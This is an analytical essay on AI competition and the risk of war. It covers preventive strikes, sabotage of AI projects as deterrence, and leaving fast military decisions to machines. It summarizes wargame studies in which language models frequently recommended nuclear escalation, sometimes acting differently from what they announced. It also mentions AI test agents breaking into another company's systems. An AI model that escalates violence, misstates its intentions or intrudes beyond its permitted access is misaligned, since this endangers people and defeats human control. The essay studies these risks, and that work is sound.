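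If an attack carried a serious risk of nuclear war, its cost might be 900, and A should wait until it was 90% sure. The United States faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union was developing nuclear weapons. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured striking first, but American leaders decided against it because of the extreme cost. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that a leading power now has another reason to hold back because other countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

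The lead might also be small or temporary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the countries are probably only months apart. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races over the quality of weapons are less likely to end in war than races over their quantity, because a new invention can change who is ahead. His argument is somewhat reassuring about AI, where progress depends heavily on new ideas, but it would be much less so if autonomous research allowed the leader to make all the later inventions too.

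### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, this plan relies on acting first.

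Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is credible because large AI projects are vulnerable to it. Their data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Sabotage would escalate in steps, with milder attacks serving as warnings before anyone considered missiles. States would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, above all autonomous AI research. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance, and would gradually add inspections.

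One objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state which halts its own project loses essentially the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and rivals stop nine projects in ten. A state that tries gets 100 on average, compared with nothing if it never tries, so it gains by trying if the project costs less than 100. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something besides the project, which would bring them closer to ordinary war.

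Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state it couldn't deter. It would slow the state's project and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. A state that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These are better arguments for delay than for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, also expects it to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

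Another objection is that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. The United States could also overestimate China's progress. If it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, it might conclude that China was close to superintelligence and attack. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at many laboratories at once. More spying would help, but the same spies could steal secrets that speed up their own country's project.

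Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway. But they also hope governments will come to see sabotage as legitimate self-defence, and that could reduce the attacker's losses. If A's loss from attacking fell from 100 to 50, it would attack at 5% suspicion instead of 10%.

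Other researchers would rather make falling behind less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the United States more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. If better defences reduced A's loss from B's lead to 250, A would have to be 40% sure before attacking made sense. But resilience can conflict with the sabotage plan, because a country that fortifies its AI projects is harder to deter. Protecting power grids and hospitals would cause less alarm than protecting the data centres where a country trains its most advanced models.

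### Delegating fast decisions

Leaders might spend weeks considering a preventive attack, but in a crisis they may have only minutes. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites political scientist James Johnson's warning that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and making the reasoning behind them hard to follow.

Suppose two countries can each disable the other's radar in ten seconds, and an officer needs three minutes to approve a response. A country that waits for the officer may lose its radar first, so both countries are tempted to let machines respond without approval. If a system produces ten false alarms a year and an officer recognises 99% of them as false, the country responds to a false alarm about once a decade. Without the officer, it responds to all ten every year. The machines on both sides could follow their instructions and still start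 a war that neither government wanted.

A government might also give up control deliberately. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system is behind it, because there is less chance that a human will back down. A state that wanted its threats to be believed would then have a reason to remove the person who could prevent a mistake.

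Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). AI could still influence such a decision by assessing the situation and drafting the options. An officer given a single recommendation and three minutes to decide would have little chance to exercise the control they formally hold.

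### Overestimating one's own systems

In the sabotage example, A was certain that its attack would work. If the attack would work only 40% of the time, A should wait until it is 25% sure that B is about to gain a lasting lead. Suppose A attacks when it is only 15% sure, because it believes its cyberweapons can't fail. It expects the attack to prevent a loss of 150 and cause a loss of 100, but the expected loss prevented is only 60.

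This mistake is hard to prevent because a government can't fully test a cyberweapon against its real target without risking discovery. Because of secrecy, each side also knows more about its own AI than about its rival's, so both may believe they are ahead. A government might also trust its AI's advice too much, especially if the system sounds confident and has been right before.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

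Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two countries were fictional but loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

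On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and the opponent saw the result but wasn't told it was accidental.

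At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are the results for each model, with the win rates leaving out games against copies:

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached full nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
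|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most conciliatory action models took was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to do so.

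GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, close to the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated it to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident, while Gemini reached it once by choice.

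The models also overestimated their ability to manage a crisis. In one game, Claude wrote that its analytical approach might make it overconfident about nuclear dynamics, then moved to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. There were therefore good reasons to escalate that had nothing to do with any drive of the models' own. The study is still relevant to obedient AI, since a system ordered to win might recommend nuclear weapons simply because they help it win. But the 95% partly reflects the scoring, and a version in which both sides lost if either used nuclear weapons would help to show how much.

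Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to support every finding with confidence. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effects of the scenario's other features.

### A larger test with fewer nuclear strikes

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, reports less alarming results. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios. They varied which real country the model was advising and how they described the situation, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

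The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Of all the models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro most often recommended nuclear use (1.9%), but it also most often recommended no escalation (58%).

The two studies disagree less than their results suggest, because the 95% is a share of games and the 2% is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would go nuclear at least once. Repetition could therefore explain a good part of the difference, and the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that kept escalating might explain much of the rest.

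The benchmark also found that the advice was unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A government that asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias.

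Earlier studies raised similar concerns. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple wargames, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

None of these studies shows what a real government would do with AI. As Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." A president has advisers, allies and voters, and may be terrified. Fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but a model in a game faces no real consequences. The benchmark's multiple-choice answers also left out common diplomatic moves, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A more useful experiment would have officials manage a simulated crisis,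 give only some of them a model's advice, and test whether it changed their decisions.

### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also remove some of the causes of war. Better intelligence analysis could help rival governments reach closer estimates of who would win and tell a harmless data centre from a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An inspecting program might be able to examine a rival's work and report only whether it broke an agreed rule, without revealing secrets. Suppose A thinks there is a 12% chance that B is about to gain a lasting lead, which is enough for A to attack in the original example. Suppose also that an inspection detects 90% of dangerous projects and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.4%, and A has no reason to attack. If it raises an alarm, the chance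 rises to about 71%, so the inspection prevents a war only when the project is harmless or B agrees to stop. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Both sides would also have to trust the inspecting program.

AI might help defenders more than attackers. Attackers currently have the advantage in cyberspace, but the security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI to help defenders more, partly because defence now depends so heavily on human work. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI and international security, think a continued build-up of drone swarms and cyberweapons would eventually favour defenders, even if the first attacks succeeded. They also point out that people have misjudged this balance in the past, as when many wrongly believed before the First World War that attackers had the advantage.

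A cautious AI adviser could also help. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines suggests that developers can make models reluctant to escalate. But GPT-5.2 lost all of those games against other models, and a government that expected to lose might switch to a more aggressive adviser. Governments would be more likely to keep cautious advisers if they could see that their rivals were using them too.

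### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, President Xi Jinping visited the United States, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to China's list of the outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The list doesn't mention human control of military AI.

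That subject came up when Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

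Bessent's wording leaves a large gap. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An automatic cyberattack on a radar station might count as a military decision without being a major action. His word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe a general who spends a day weighing the options or an officer who presses a button after ten seconds.

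A direct channel for discussing incidents could be useful even without an agreement on weapons. In Payne's games, a model's opponent never learned which escalations were accidents. With a channel, if an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered an attack. China would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Shared logs or an independent investigation would make the explanation more credible.

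The talks have not ended the competition. Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
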